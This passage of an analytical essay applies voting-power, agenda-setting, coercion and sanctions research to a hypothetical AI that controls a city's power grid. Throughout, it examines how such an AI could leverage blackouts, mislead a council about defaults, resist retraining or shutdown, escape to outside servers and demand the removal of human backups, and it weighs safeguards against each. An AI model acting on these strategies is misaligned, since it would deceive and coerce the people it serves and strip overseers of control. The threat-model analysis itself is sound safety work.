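Disruption has the same structure. Whoever controls a chokepoint can start an outage without anyone's consent, and other people can do little to prevent one until they regain control of the chokepoint or find a way around it. But Coleman's measures apply to one kind of decision at a time, and a high score on one kind doesn't carry over to another. In the city example, the group with the switch scores 1 on the power to initiate a blackout. If the council decides what the schools teach and the group has no vote on the council, it can't change the result under any combination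 of votes, so its power to block and its power to initiate are both zero for the curriculum.

People can also hold vetoes over an AI. If its data centre depended on a power company or repair crew that could not be replaced, either one could stop the data centre without help, though neither could run it alone. The AI could therefore hold a veto over a city's electricity while several groups of people held vetoes over the AI. Neither side could use its veto to make the other do anything in particular unless it could turn the veto into a threat.

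### What the measures leave out

Coleman's measures rest on assumptions that a real case of coercion would break. They treat each vote as a yes or no to a proposal that somebody has already written, so they ignore who chooses the wording. A veto holder who chooses the wording can do much more than block proposals ("When a veto holder can choose the result"). An AI holding a chokepoint could write its own demands, such as a particular law or a particular amount of electricity, and ask for less if people refused.

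The measures also treat every combination of votes as equally likely, as if each member tossed a coin. Leech defends this as a description of what the rules allow, since members have a right to vote either way, and not as a prediction of how they will vote. Napel and Widgrén (2002), in *Strategic Power Revisited*, think the assumption makes sense for designing a fair voting system, where members' current preferences shouldn't count. But they point out that votes are rarely independent in practice, because members negotiate coalitions and have stable preferences. The political scientists Garrett and Tsebelis had similarly criticised research on the European Union for trying to explain its decisions with indices that ignore what governments want and how they pursue it.

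The decisions of people facing an AI's demand would be even less like independent coin tosses. Fear of the same blackout could push most of them towards giving in, or anger at it could push them towards resisting. The coin-toss assumption also makes the American power to initiate look so tiny. If 178 countries vote at random, support will almost never reach 85%, but it easily can if they have agreed on a proposal beforehand.

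Coleman's measures also leave out bargaining, and he did this on purpose. Earlier measures treated a vote as a contest over a prize that the winners would share. He thought this was usually wrong, because a new law or public service has fixed consequences for each member, which the winners can't divide among themselves. He allowed exceptions, such as a party convention where the delegations that back the winning candidate share out the jobs. Extortion can also involve something to divide. If an AI offers to restore a city's electricity in return for money, the two sides can haggle over the amount. It is less obvious how they could compromise if the AI demands control of the police.

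For a chokepoint, the most important thing Coleman's model leaves out is threats. A member can affect the result only with its own votes and can't punish anyone for voting the other way. Suppose the large member of the five-member body makes a proposal and can threaten to harm the small members if they refuse. At a quota of seven, it needs all four of them to agree.

| Chance that each small member agrees | Proposal passes if it needs 5 votes | Proposal passes if it needs 7 votes |
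|---|---|---|
| 50% (no threat) | 69% | 6% |
| 90% (the threat frightens them) | Over 99% | 66% |
| 20% (the threat angers them) | 18% | 0.2% |

A veto holder could therefore use threats to gain much of the directive power that its votes don't provide, but it could also lose the support it already had if a threat backfired. The arithmetic can't show which is more likely. It also leaves out what happens after the vote, when people would still have to carry out the decision.

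Napel and Widgrén suggest measuring a member's power by comparing the actual outcome with the one that would have followed if the member had acted differently. This helps to separate power from luck, a distinction they take from the philosopher Brian Barry. They criticise an index that counts members as powerful when results tend to fall close to what those members want. In their example, three voters choose between −1, 0 and 1, and the status quo is 0. One voter always wants 0, while the other two are equally likely to want any of the three options. The result differs from 0 only when these two both want −1 or both want 1, so the first voter is on average closest to the result. The index therefore ranks that voter as the most powerful, though a voter who likes the status quo may simply be lucky.

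An AI could be lucky in the same way. If a company builds a data centre for profit, an AI that wanted one gets it without directing anybody. The AI had directive power only if the company would have built something else, or nothing, had the AI wanted that instead.

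## When a veto holder can choose the result

Coleman's measures take the proposal as given. In many decisions, one party, the agenda setter, writes the proposal and everyone else can only accept or reject it. The agenda setter's power depends on the default outcome, which is what happens if the others refuse. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, worked out how far an agenda setter can move a result when the default is bad.

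### The agenda-setter model

Their main case is a vote on a public budget.

1. The law fixes the default, which might be zero or last year's budget. The setter can't change it.
2. The setter, such as a school superintendent, proposes a single figure. Nobody else may propose another.
3. Each voter compares the proposal with the default and votes for the one they prefer.
4. The setter wants to spend as much as possible and knows what the voters want, so it proposes the largest budget that half of them would still choose over the default.

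To simplify, suppose that all the voters have the same ideal budget, *v*, and care only about how far the actual budget is from it. If the default, *r*, is below *v*, they will accept a budget that is above *v* by up to the same amount, which makes the most they will accept 2*v* − *r*. The setter proposes that figure, or its own ideal if that is lower. Each dollar taken off the default therefore adds a dollar to the most the setter can get. *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty 2004) derives the same formula for the most that voters will accept in the case of bills sent to a president, where the president takes the voters' place.

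When voters differ, the formula is no longer exact, but lowering the default never reduces what the setter can get and usually increases it. If the default is already as high as the median voter wants, the setter can't get any more.

In one of Romer and Rosenthal's examples, a highway department must demolish an old bridge to build a new one. The worse the old bridge is, the more money voters will approve for the new one, although its ideal size doesn't depend on the old one's condition. If the old bridge is bad enough, the department gets a budget that every voter would rather cut. So voters may be better off if a department can collect some tax without asking them, because the guaranteed minimum improves what they get if they reject its proposal. For the same reason, Romer and Rosenthal warned that "zero-base" budgeting, which reviews programmes from scratch instead of from last year's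 budget, could strengthen the agencies it was supposed to restrain.

### The veto, the proposal and the default

Suppose an operator runs a city's power grid. The city council wants to give it a budget of 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the operator wants 100. The operator can veto any budget.

| Default budget | Council proposes, operator can veto | Only the operator can propose |
|---|---|---|
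| 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 20 | 50 | 80 |
| 40 | 50 | 60 |
| 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 80 | 80 | 80 |

With a default of 40, the operator gains nothing from its veto. The council proposes 50, and the operator accepts because 50 is closer to 100 than 40 is. If only the operator can propose, it proposes 60, which the council likes as much as the default. If the operator can also push the default down to 0, for instance by shutting down the grid unless there is a deal, it gets 100.

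Lowering the default to 0 doesn't help an operator that can't propose a budget. The council still offers 50, and the operator accepts because a budget of 0 would be even worse for it than for the council. To reach 100 from a default of 40, the operator needs the veto and control of both the proposal and the default.

### School budgets in Oregon

Oregon's school districts could raise a certain amount of local tax each year without a vote. The state calculated this default amount from each district's finances in 1916, plus 6% a year, so it had little to do with what voters wanted in the 1970s. In many districts it was zero. To spend more, the school board had to win a referendum, and if it lost every attempt, the schools had to manage on the default.

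In *If at First You Don't Succeed* (1982), Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal compared the budgets proposed in 111 of these districts for the 1971–72 school year. They estimated that schools needed about $211 per pupil to stay open. After allowing for household income, the cost of school spending to each taxpayer and the number of pupils per family, they found that districts with a default just below that level proposed budgets 14.3% higher than districts just above it. The threat of closure was real, because some Oregon schools had closed for months after failed votes.

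Voters also thought the default was worse than it was. State aid averaged $229 per pupil and would have arrived whatever the result, but they voted as if it didn't exist. If they had known about it, they would have seen the default as above the closure level in nearly all the districts. The threat that helped the setters was therefore partly based on the voters' mistake.

The comparison doesn't perfectly fit the simplest version of the model. Among districts above the closure level, those with higher defaults proposed slightly higher budgets, whereas the model predicts lower ones. Romer and Rosenthal's later version, in which turnout is uncertain, allows either result. Districts may also have differed in ways the researchers didn't measure.

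A change in the law provided a second test. From 1987 to 1990, Oregon set each district's default at no less than its previous year's spending. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, found that this "safety net" sharply limited the setters' ability to use the default as a threat. District size may matter too. *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, a study of Oregon districts that held referenda between 1981 and 1986, found that large districts used low defaults and the implied threat of closure to get more spending than voters wanted.

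### What a veto achieves by itself

The American president can veto a bill but can't write one into law, and Congress can override the veto with two-thirds of both chambers. Presidents rarely use the veto. Cameron, in *The Presidential Veto*, counts 434 vetoes between 1945 and 1992, on about 2% of the bills Congress passed. For very important bills passed when the president's opponents controlled Congress, the rate reached 20%. Congress often changes a bill beforehand to avoid a veto, so the low totals don't show that the veto is weak.

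Presidents also win concessions by vetoing bills or threatening to. According to Wikisum's *Cameron*, a set of student notes on Cameron's book about vetoes, Congress made some concessions in 80% of the vetoed bills that it passed again. But the concessions mostly limit what Congress can do to the president. In a study of government spending that Cameron and McCarty describe, the veto gave presidents strong power when they wanted to cut budgets and much less when they wanted to increase them. A president who wants more money than Congress offers is like the grid operator with a default of 40, because refusing the offer only makes the result worse for the president.

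The political scientist George Tsebelis generalised this point in his theory of veto players, the people or bodies that must agree to a change. Adding a veto player can make the status quo harder to change but never easier. If one veto player wants 30 on the budget scale and another wants 70, neither will let the other move a budget already between those figures. An AI that became a veto player could help freeze existing arrangements, but it couldn't get new ones unless the other veto players preferred them too.

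A veto becomes much stronger if its holder can act first. Under President George W. Bush, the CIA used waterboarding, which many people consider torture, on terrorism suspects. Congress passed a bill banning it in 2008, but Bush vetoed the bill and Congress failed to override him. Cameron uses the case to show how a president can direct an agency to create a new status quo and then protect it with the veto. In the grid example, an operator able to raise its own budget to 80 could keep it there by blocking every cut, without proposing anything. This is directive power, but it comes from the operator's ability to change the budget.

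### When the right to propose changes hands

In a model that David Baron and John Ferejohn published in 1989, members of a legislature bargain over how to divide a sum of money. Suppose that five members are dividing $100 by majority vote. In each round, a randomly chosen member makes an offer, and the money loses a tenth of its value each time they fail to agree. Someone who refuses an offer can expect about $20 in the next round, which is worth $18 now. The proposer therefore offers two of the others $18 each, keeps $64 and gives the remaining two nothing.

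The table shows how much one of the five, Ann, gets on average under different rules. It assumes that people judge each offer only by what they would expect to get if they refused it.

| Ann's position | Her average share |
|---|---|
| She has the same turn to propose as the others and no veto | $20 |
| She has the same turn to propose as the others and a veto | $58 |
| She has a veto but never proposes | $0 |
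| She always proposes and has no veto | $100 |

If Ann never gets to make an offer, her veto is worthless, because refusing an offer only brings her another one just as bad. But if she sometimes gets to make one, the veto is worth a great deal, because everyone else has to buy her agreement. A veto over money can therefore be more valuable than a veto over policy, provided its holder sometimes gets to make the offer.

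Real people wouldn't accept quite such one-sided deals. In experiments on the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to divide a sum and the other can accept the offer or leave both with nothing. Cameron and McCarty note that proposers typically offer more than theory predicts and that people sometimes reject small offers.

### Conditions the setter needs

The operator's power to choose the result depends partly on nobody else being able to make counter-proposals. If the council can amend the operator's budget, it changes the proposed 100 to the 50 it prefers. The operator then has to accept 50 or live with the default. This works even with a default of 0, as long as the operator also prefers 50 to nothing. Rival proposals have a similar effect, since competing proposers have to offer what the median voter wants. But people also have to use their votes well to limit the power of whoever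 sets the agenda. According to *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, earlier theorists thought an agenda setter had nearly dictatorial influence over people who vote for whichever option they like better at each step, and much less over people who think ahead. The paper argues that the kinds of agenda legislatures really use give setters more influence, even over people who think ahead.

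**Known preferences.** An operator that misjudges the council can ask for too much. Suppose the default is 40 and the council's ideal is either 50 or 45. A council that wants 50 will accept 60, but one that wants 45 will accept only 50. The operator can safely propose 50, or propose 60 and risk getting 40. The risk is worth taking only if the chance that the council wants 45 is below 50%. With a default of 0, the operator chooses between a safe 90 and a risky 100, and the risk is worth taking only if that chance is below 10%. A worse default lets the operator demand more, but the operator also loses more if it guesses wrong.

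Uncertainty gives people a reason to look tougher than they are. A president may threaten to veto a bill he would sign, or actually veto it, hoping for a better one.

Extra rounds of bargaining don't help people if the setter knows exactly what they want. Cameron and McCarty explain that in the final round the setter can make the same offer as in a single vote. Everyone can foresee this, so nobody gains by refusing earlier. Refusing can help when the setter is unsure what people want. In one of Cameron and McCarty's examples, rescaled to 0–100, the default is 0 and the setter wants 100. It plans to ask for 100 first and settle for 50 if refused. A moderate opponent whose ideal is 60 accepts 100 only if refusing carries at least a 60% risk that talks will collapse.

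In Oregon, repeated votes mostly favoured the schools. Of the 111 districts, 69 passed their first proposal, 25 their second, 13 their third and four their fourth. When the first vote failed, 16 of the 42 boards put the same budget to voters again, three raised it slightly, and only ten cut it by more than 2%. *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1979) had modelled a budget setter that starts high and lowers its proposal after each defeat, but Ladha and colleagues found little sign of this. Some voters may have changed their minds as school closures came nearer.

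However, all these rounds took place within one year, and the default stayed the same. With more time, people can improve it. If backup generators raised the city's default from 0 to 20 and then to 40, the operator's best demand would fall from 100 to 80 and then to 60. The operator can also benefit from more time if it is more patient than the council or uses each gain to strengthen its next demand.

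**An enforceable deal.** A school budget that wins a referendum becomes law, and officials collect the tax. An operator that wins a deal by cutting off power has no such guarantee. The council might agree to pay 100 to get the lights back on, then stop paying once it has generators. Or it might refuse the deal because it doubts that the operator will restore power. The operator keeps what it won only while it can still cut the power, and the council will try to take that ability away.

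A setter's threat is weaker if others doubt that it would carry it out. An Oregon school superintendent didn't have to convince anyone that he was willing to close the schools, because the money ran out if voters refused the budget. A setter that controls the default is harder to believe, because if it can shut down the grid, it can usually turn it on again. A default of 0 is even worse for the operator than for the council, so if the council refused, the operator would rather go back to 40. A council that expects this will treat 40 as the real default and accept no more than 60. The operator could avoid this problem by making the shutdown automatic or irreversible, but then a mistake would leave the operator with a ruined grid too.

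This condition is hard to meet for an AI that still depends on human workers and industry, because a long blackout would damage its own supplies.

### An AI that runs a system and drafts the options

Suppose the operator is an AI that drafts budgets and operating plans for the grid each year, and the council chooses among them. The AI leaves out any plan that would let people run the grid without it. It has no formal monopoly over proposals, but it may have one in practice if council members lack the time or knowledge to write a workable plan themselves.

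The AI would have some advantages over a school superintendent. It might know the council's preferences well from years of messages and past decisions. Because it runs the grid, it could carry out the chosen plan itself, without depending on officials who might delay. It also might not need to make a threat. Oregon's voters overestimated the danger of voting no because they overlooked state aid, and an AI could cause the same mistake by exaggerating how badly the grid would run under human control. Suppose the council wants a budget of 50 and the true default is 40. If the council believes the default is 20, it will accept a budget of 80, which is 30 above what it wants, when refusing would have left it only 10 below.

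This influence extends only to decisions people ask the AI to draft options for, so an AI that writes grid budgets can't put the school curriculum on the council's list. Where the AI does draft the options, people can weaken its position in several ways. In the table below, the true default is 20, but the AI's reports make it look like 0. The AI wants 100 and the council wants 50.

| Safeguard | Default the council expects | Budget it ends up with |
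|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 |
| Independent engineers check the AI's reports | 20 | 80 |
| The city installs and tests a backup system | 40 | 60 |
| The council can amend the AI's plan | 0 | 50 |

Independent advice corrects the council's understanding of the default but doesn't change the default. A backup system improves the default, as Oregon's safety net did, but the city has to test it, since an untested backup may fail and a council that doesn't trust it will keep giving way. The advice must also be independent of the AI. If the engineers rely on the AI's data, or use a second AI with the same aims, they may repeat its mistakes or lies.

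In the model, the right to amend does most to protect the council, because it works even when the default is terrible. It is also the hardest protection to use, because the council has to know what it wants and somebody has to turn an instruction like "spend half as much" into a plan that keeps the lights on. If only the AI can do that, it can report that every cheaper plan is unsafe, or accept the amended plan and carry it out badly. People therefore need enough engineers of their own to write a plan and check that the AI is following it. Keeping that team is easier than rebuilding it after everyone has left.

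## Threats that deter and threats that compel

An AI that controlled a city's electricity could order people not to shut it down, or order them to build it a new data centre. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the American economist Thomas Schelling explained why orders to act are usually harder to enforce than orders to refrain. He also coined the word "compellence", because English had no obvious counterpart to "deterrence".

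### Schelling's argument

Deterring someone mostly means making preparations and then waiting. A driver who parks across a road can sit there all day, because a collision happens only if somebody else drives into him. Making him move is harder, because another driver has to approach too fast to stop, yet leave him enough time to pull away.

A deterrent threat can also be much larger than a compelling one. A tripwire can be set to cause an explosion out of all proportion to what it protects, since the bomb never goes off if people believe in it. Someone who holds up the same bomb and orders people to move won't be believed until he throws it, and by then the damage is done. Compelling therefore often means hurting the target first and stopping when it complies. The coercer has to withstand the harm to itself for as long as that takes, and an AI that relied on the city for technicians and spare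 parts might not hold out for long.

Some threats, if carried out, would also destroy the thing the coercer wants. Schelling mentions a film in which a pirate holds a knife to a captive's throat to make him say where some money is hidden. The mate laughs, because a dead man can't tell them.

Timing also matters more when a threat is meant to compel than when it is meant to deter. "Move back or we shoot" needs a deadline, because otherwise the target can keep putting off compliance, while "If you cross this line, we shoot" can stand indefinitely. The deadline has to be long enough for the target to comply but short enough that it still needs to.

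Demands for action also leave more room for dispute than demands for inaction. Schelling points out that "Leave me alone" is simple while "Cooperate" is open-ended. An AI that needed only non-interference could make the simpler demand. If it wanted a data centre built, it would have to specify the size, site and completion date, and then judge whether slow progress was defiance or an ordinary construction delay.

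Finally, a target that obeys an order to act has to give way in public. Fidel Castro once cut off the water to the American naval base at Guantánamo Bay. Schelling argues that if an earthquake had dried up the supply, the Americans might have left because bringing water by tanker cost too much. Leaving because Castro had cut it off would have been a conspicuous surrender. A target that is deterred doesn't have to admit it. The Soviet Union could always say that it had never intended to attack Western Europe. A coercer can spare its target some embarrassment by making demands privately or keeping them vague, but then the target may not know what to do.

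### Promising to stop

"One more step and I shoot" works as a threat only if the other person believes that standing still is safe. A deterrer confirms this implied promise every day that it doesn't shoot. An actor that uses a threat to compel someone to retreat a mile has to convince him that it won't demand a second mile, and it has no such record to show him.

The promise is hardest to make when compliance takes a long time, as with making regular payments or building a data centre. Schelling says the coercer then needs a pledge, a hostage or a threat it can repeat. For example, when British aircraft bombed the villages of rebellious Arab tribes, Britain's terms for stopping included handing over hostages, partly so that it could enforce the settlement without bombing again.

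A threat is also more likely to work if it is clearly connected to the demand. A grid operator that threatens a blackout in a dispute over electricity prices is easy to understand. A group that made the same threat to get new school lessons would have to explain what electricity has to do with the curriculum, and why it wouldn't demand control of the police next.

For coercion to work, the target must believe both that defiance will bring punishment and that compliance will bring restraint. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that scholars have neglected the second belief. Reid Pauly's *The Art of Coercion* (2025) describes an "assurance dilemma", in which steps that make a threat more believable make the promise of restraint less so. An AI that extended its control from one city's power grid to those of fifty cities would make its threat more convincing,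 but it would also give people more reason to expect further demands.

Pauly gives several reasons why a target may expect punishment whatever it does. The coercer may have other demands outstanding. Another coercer may punish the target anyway, which would matter if different AIs held different chokepoints and a deal with one didn't bind the rest. A concession may reveal something the coercer didn't know, such as a secret weapons programme, and so invite new threats. He suggests that a coercer reward partial concessions with partial relief, show that it controls any allies who might spoil the deal, and tell the target what it already knows about the target's activities.

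Some of the evidence on assurances counts against his view. *The Cost-Capitulation Paradox*, a dissertation that catalogues American presidents' compellent threats since 1970 using more than 124,000 archival documents, reports results that cast doubt on theories about assurances, reputation and costly signals.

### Disagreement over the status quo

Whether a threat deters or compels depends on what one takes to be the existing situation. In the 1950s the United States threatened China to protect Taiwan, and Americans regarded this as deterrence. The political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein argued in 1989 that from Beijing's point of view it was compellence, because it forced China to accept the division of its own country.

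*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) uses only physical facts to tell compellent threats from deterrent ones. A threat is compellent if it demands a material change and deterrent if it defends the current situation, regardless of who has the better claim. In 1996, Greece and Turkey took turns planting flags on a disputed island and warning each other off. Under this rule neither was compelling the other, because each had taken what it wanted before making its demand. A state can therefore replace a compellent threat with a deterrent one by first seizing land without making a threat and then defending it.

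An AI could gain in the same way. If it had already copied itself to servers beyond its developer's reach, threatening anyone who came after it would be deterrence. If it were still under the developer's control, threatening the developer to get released would be compellence. The demand "Don't retrain me" is harder to classify. If the company has never retrained the model, the AI is defending the status quo. If the company retrains it every few months, the AI is telling people to stop something they already do, which Schelling thinks is partly compellence. The next training run will go ahead unless the AI acts first or makes people believe that it will act.

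### Military threats since 1918

Sechser collected 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which one or more states demanded that another make a material change and threatened force if it refused. He left out wartime threats, threats against rebel groups and implied demands. The target complied in full in 87 episodes, or 41.4%. Two earlier studies of deterrence found that threats to protect an ally succeeded about 59% and 50% of the time. The gap fits Schelling's argument, but Sechser calls the comparison tentative because states may deter and compel in different circumstances.

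Threats succeeded in 50% of cases where the challenger did something visible, such as mobilising troops, and in 12.5% of the others. This supports Schelling's view that a coercer has to set a compellent threat in motion before people believe it. There is less support for his claim about deadlines, since few of the threats carried an explicit one.

Challengers that spent more on their armed forces than the target succeeded 36% of the time, compared with 60% for those that spent less. Sechser suggests that a powerful challenger gives the target more reason to protect its reputation for standing firm. But this is a simple comparison, and powerful states may also attempt harder things. Pauly reports that American threats have succeeded 18%, 29% or 31% of the time, depending on how one counts.

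In *Standoffs*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) used the same episodes to ask whether nuclear weapons help states compel others. They counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger didn't have to use force.

| Challenger | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Has nuclear weapons | 20% |
| Has no nuclear weapons | 32% |
| Has nuclear weapons and the target has none | 16% |
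| All other cases | 33% |

Sechser and Fuhrmann found that, after they allowed for the stakes, the balance of conventional forces and other factors, the difference in success rates between nuclear and non-nuclear challengers was no longer statistically significant. Having a larger arsenal didn't help either. The United States had thousands of warheads but couldn't frighten North Korea into releasing a captured ship in 1968 or Iran into freeing American embassy staff in 1979. Sechser and Fuhrmann explain that nuclear weapons can destroy a city but are bad at capturing one, and that a state using them in a limited dispute would lose more than it could gain. The same doubt would apply to an AI that threatened a catastrophe to get a data centre, though it might find such a threat more useful for preventing its own shutdown.

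The political scientist Matthew Kroenig reached a different conclusion in 2013. He studied 52 pairs of opposing states from 20 crises between nuclear powers and found that the side with more nuclear weapons was more likely to prevail. In 2009, Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal had found that nuclear states tended to win crises against non-nuclear ones, but that the advantage shrank or disappeared when both sides had nuclear weapons.

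Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of cases. Kroenig, Beardsley and Asal drew theirs from a general database of international crises, which records who won each crisis, whether or not a threat brought about the win. Sechser and Fuhrmann cite an analysis which found that about 85% of the database's entries contain no coercive threat. The database records the 1964 rescue of hostages in the Congo as a victory for the United States and a defeat for the Soviet Union, although neither had threatened the other. It also counts the 1991 Gulf War as an American success, although Iraq rejected the ultimatum and American troops had to drive it out of Kuwait.

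Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb?*, object to both sides' statistics because most of the threats and crises they counted involved no nuclear threat. They found only ten cases since 1945 in which a state explicitly or tacitly threatened nuclear use to change the status quo. They judge that three of these (30%) plausibly succeeded, against Japan in 1945, the Soviet Union in 1962 and China in 1969. With so few cases, reading one crisis differently would change the success rate considerably.

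### Threats that leave no trace

These success rates describe threats that states chose to make openly, which may be an unusual sample. Suppose a powerful country wants something from 100 weaker ones. Sixty give way as soon as they sense trouble, so it never has to threaten them. Twenty look so stubborn that it doesn't threaten them either. It threatens the other 20, and ten comply. Its threats would have a recorded success rate of 50%, although it got what it wanted from 70 of the 100 countries. If it had also threatened the 20 stubborn countries and failed each time, the rate would have been 25%, with no difference in its power.

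Successful deterrence is even harder to count. If nobody attacks, the threat may have worked or there may never have been a plan to attack. Lebow and Stein (1990) criticised two prominent studies of deterrence for not dealing adequately with this problem. Sechser thinks the problem is less serious for compellence, because a challenger is unlikely to demand something that the target was about to give up anyway.

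Sechser and Fuhrmann checked whether nuclear states did badly because they saved their threats for the hardest disputes. Only 51% of nuclear states' demands concerned territory or leadership, compared with 72% for other challengers. A statistical model that estimated both whether a state would make a threat and whether it would work gave results similar to the original model's. These checks make it less likely that harder disputes explain the poor record, but they can't account for cases where a state got its way without having to make a threat.

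Downes and Glaser distinguish nuclear threats that the target expected from those that surprised it. A target that expects a nuclear threat and stays in the dispute has already decided that the issue is worth the danger, so the balance of weapons no longer predicts who will give way. Japan couldn't have weighed that danger in 1945, because it didn't know that the United States had the bomb. Their later journal article, *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (2026), keeps this distinction.

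An AI that had secretly gained control of a power grid might also take people by surprise. Its first threat could then be more likely to succeed than past threats have been on average, because nobody would have had time to prepare or to decide which demands to refuse even at the risk of a blackout. Later threats would lose that advantage.

### The record of economic sanctions

Cutting a country off from trade or finance is closer than bombing to what the holder of a chokepoint might do. The best-known count of how often such sanctions succeed is in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (third edition, 2007), by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott, Kimberly Ann Elliott and Barbara Oegg. They give each episode two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the country imposing the sanctions got its way and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They count an episode as a success if the product of the two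 scores is 9 or more. By this measure, 70 of 204 episodes succeeded, or 34%.

The political scientist Robert Pape thought this was far too generous. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), he reviewed the 40 successes among the 115 cases in the second edition and accepted only five, a success rate of about 4%. He judged that military force had decided 18 of the others and that the target had made no real concession in eight. Six were ordinary trade disputes, and three were too unclear to classify.

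Elliott replied that sanctions can contribute to a result without producing it alone. Both counts may therefore be reasonable, since Hufbauer and his colleagues measure whether sanctions help, while Pape measures whether they can replace force. Pape's standard is more relevant to an AI that could cut off supplies but had no army.

Selection affects this record too, because studies that cover only imposed sanctions will miss many of the easier successes. Drezner found in 2003 that disputes settled before threatened sanctions were imposed produced larger concessions than those in which the sanctions went ahead. A later database by Clifton Morgan, Navin Bapat and Yoshiharu Kobayashi covers more than 1,400 cases from 1945 to 2005 and includes threats that were never carried out.

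### Punishing people or defeating their plans

Pape's earlier book, *Bombing to Win* (1996), distinguishes two ways of coercing a country from the air. Punishment means hurting its population until its leaders can't bear the harm. Denial means convincing the leaders that their military strategy will fail, so that holding out gains them nothing. Cutting off a supply such as electricity may be either punishment or denial in Pape's sense, depending on what it stops.

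Pape compared 33 bombing campaigns and concluded that punishment rarely worked, while military denial sometimes did. His clearest contrast comes from Vietnam. Between 1965 and 1968, American bombing failed to make North Vietnam stop supporting the war in the South, which was then largely a guerrilla war that needed few supplies. In 1972 the North launched an offensive with tanks and artillery, which used large amounts of fuel and ammunition. Bombing could stop that offensive, and the North accepted terms it had previously refused. Michael Horowitz and Dan Reiter's 2001 statistical study of air coercion from 1917 to 1999 similarly found that it worked better when the target's forces were vulnerable, but not when its civilians were.

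Japan's surrender in 1945 is the hardest case for Pape, because it followed the atomic bombing of two cities. He argues that the naval blockade and the Soviet attack had already convinced Japan's army that it couldn't defend the home islands. Downes and Glaser count the surrender as a plausible success for the nuclear threat. The two explanations are difficult to separate, because the bombings and the Soviet attack happened within a few days of each other. Schelling adds that the surrender depended partly on a shift of authority inside the Japanese government. Hurting a population doesn't necessarily put pressure on the people who make the decision.

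A citywide blackout is mainly punishment. To practise military denial, an AI would have to convince people that every plan for regaining control would fail. It might, for instance, disable each generator they brought in and lock out each team of engineers. That would take more than the ability to cut the power, because the AI would have to find and defeat responses that people were still inventing. If it couldn't, the outcome would depend on how long civilians could endure the blackout, and so largely on their supplies.

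### Small demands and large ones

Success also depends on how much the coercer asks for. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* sorts sanctions episodes by the main aim of the country imposing them.

| Aim of the sanctions | Episodes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A modest change of policy | 43 | 51% |
| A change of government or a move to democracy | 80 | 31% |
| Weakening the target's military power | 29 | 31% |
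| Stopping a military adventure | 19 | 21% |
| Another major change of policy | 33 | 30% |

Modest demands succeeded most often, though they still failed about half the time. The gap would probably change under Pape's stricter rules, which leave too few successes to compare. Modest demands often go to friendly countries that have other reasons to cooperate, so the size of the demand may not explain the whole difference.

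The military data are less helpful here, because Sechser doesn't report how often each kind of demand succeeded. Of his 210 episodes, 123 included a demand for territory, 99 a demand for a change of policy and 23 a demand for a change of leadership. Small demands also fail, as when North Korea and Cambodia each refused to free a captured crew under American threat, though they would have given up very little by doing so.

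Large demands are likely to fail more often than small ones. Schelling observes that some rulers have everything to lose and little to save by yielding, so compliance may require a revolt against them. If the demand is that a government step down, for example, the people who must comply are those it would ruin. A target that gives up its means of defence must also trust the coercer's promise of restraint just as it loses the ability to punish a broken promise.

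In *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula*, Pauly treats the demand to give up nuclear weapons as compellent and argues that pressing it can undermine deterrence. Pauly finds at least 21 occasions on which states threatened sanctions or force to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Governments that want these weapons often fear the countries ordering them to stop, so the threat confirms their reason for wanting them. His detailed cases include South Africa and Libya, which gave up their programmes, and he attributes such concessions partly to assurances that compliance would bring relief.

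Demands for a change of government have also sometimes succeeded. Sechser's list of successful threats by nuclear states includes the American threat that removed the Trujillo regime in the Dominican Republic in 1961 and a threat against Haiti in the 1990s. Haiti's military rulers agreed to leave in 1994 when American troops were already on their way, so refusing would have gained them little. Both targets were small countries whose rulers the United States could have removed by force.

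An AI without that kind of force would be in a weaker position. It might get money or a guaranteed electricity supply by threatening a blackout. But to make its control last, it would have to demand that people scrap their backup generators, dismiss the engineers who could run the grid without it and stop building rival AIs. People who gave up these defences could not refuse the next demand.

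## What strikes and embargoes have won by withholding supplies

When miners stop digging coal or a state stops selling oil, they are betting that the other side will give in first. Usually neither side can overpower the other, so the outcome depends largely on how long each can hold out. An AI that cut off a supply but had no army would be in a similar contest with the people who relied on that supply.

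### How long each side can wait

Endurance time is how long a population can hold out after losing a supply. In the simplest model:

endurance time = stock ÷ (daily use − daily substitute supply)

A city's 60-day stock of fuel lasts 60 days if the city keeps using fuel at the same rate and finds no other source. If substitutes and rationing together cut the amount it draws from the stock each day by two-thirds, the fuel lasts 180 days.

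| Share of need covered by substitutes and rationing | How long a 60-day stock lasts |
|---|---|
| None | 60 days |
| Half | 120 days |
| Two-thirds | 180 days |
| 90% | 600 days |
| All | Indefinitely |

In 2026, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran at the end of February, Iran largely closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. From March to September, world oil supply averaged 8 million barrels a day less than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026), which summarises a report by the International Energy Agency. But oil use also fell, by 5 million barrels a day in the second quarter, so stocks had to cover only part of the loss. They shrank by 2.7 million barrels a day between February and July, to just under 7.9 billion barrels, according to Argus Media. At that rate they would last about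 eight years, compared with less than three if they had to replace all 8 million barrels a day.

Both figures are too optimistic, because some of that oil fills pipelines or is already being shipped to buyers. A total also hides shortages of particular products, such as diesel, which hospitals need for their generators and can't replace with crude oil. Financial Express' *How can the world face a 1.7 million bpd oil surplus* reports that one benchmark crude price fell from $136 a barrel in early October to about $93 in November, while European diesel still cost 77% more than before the war.

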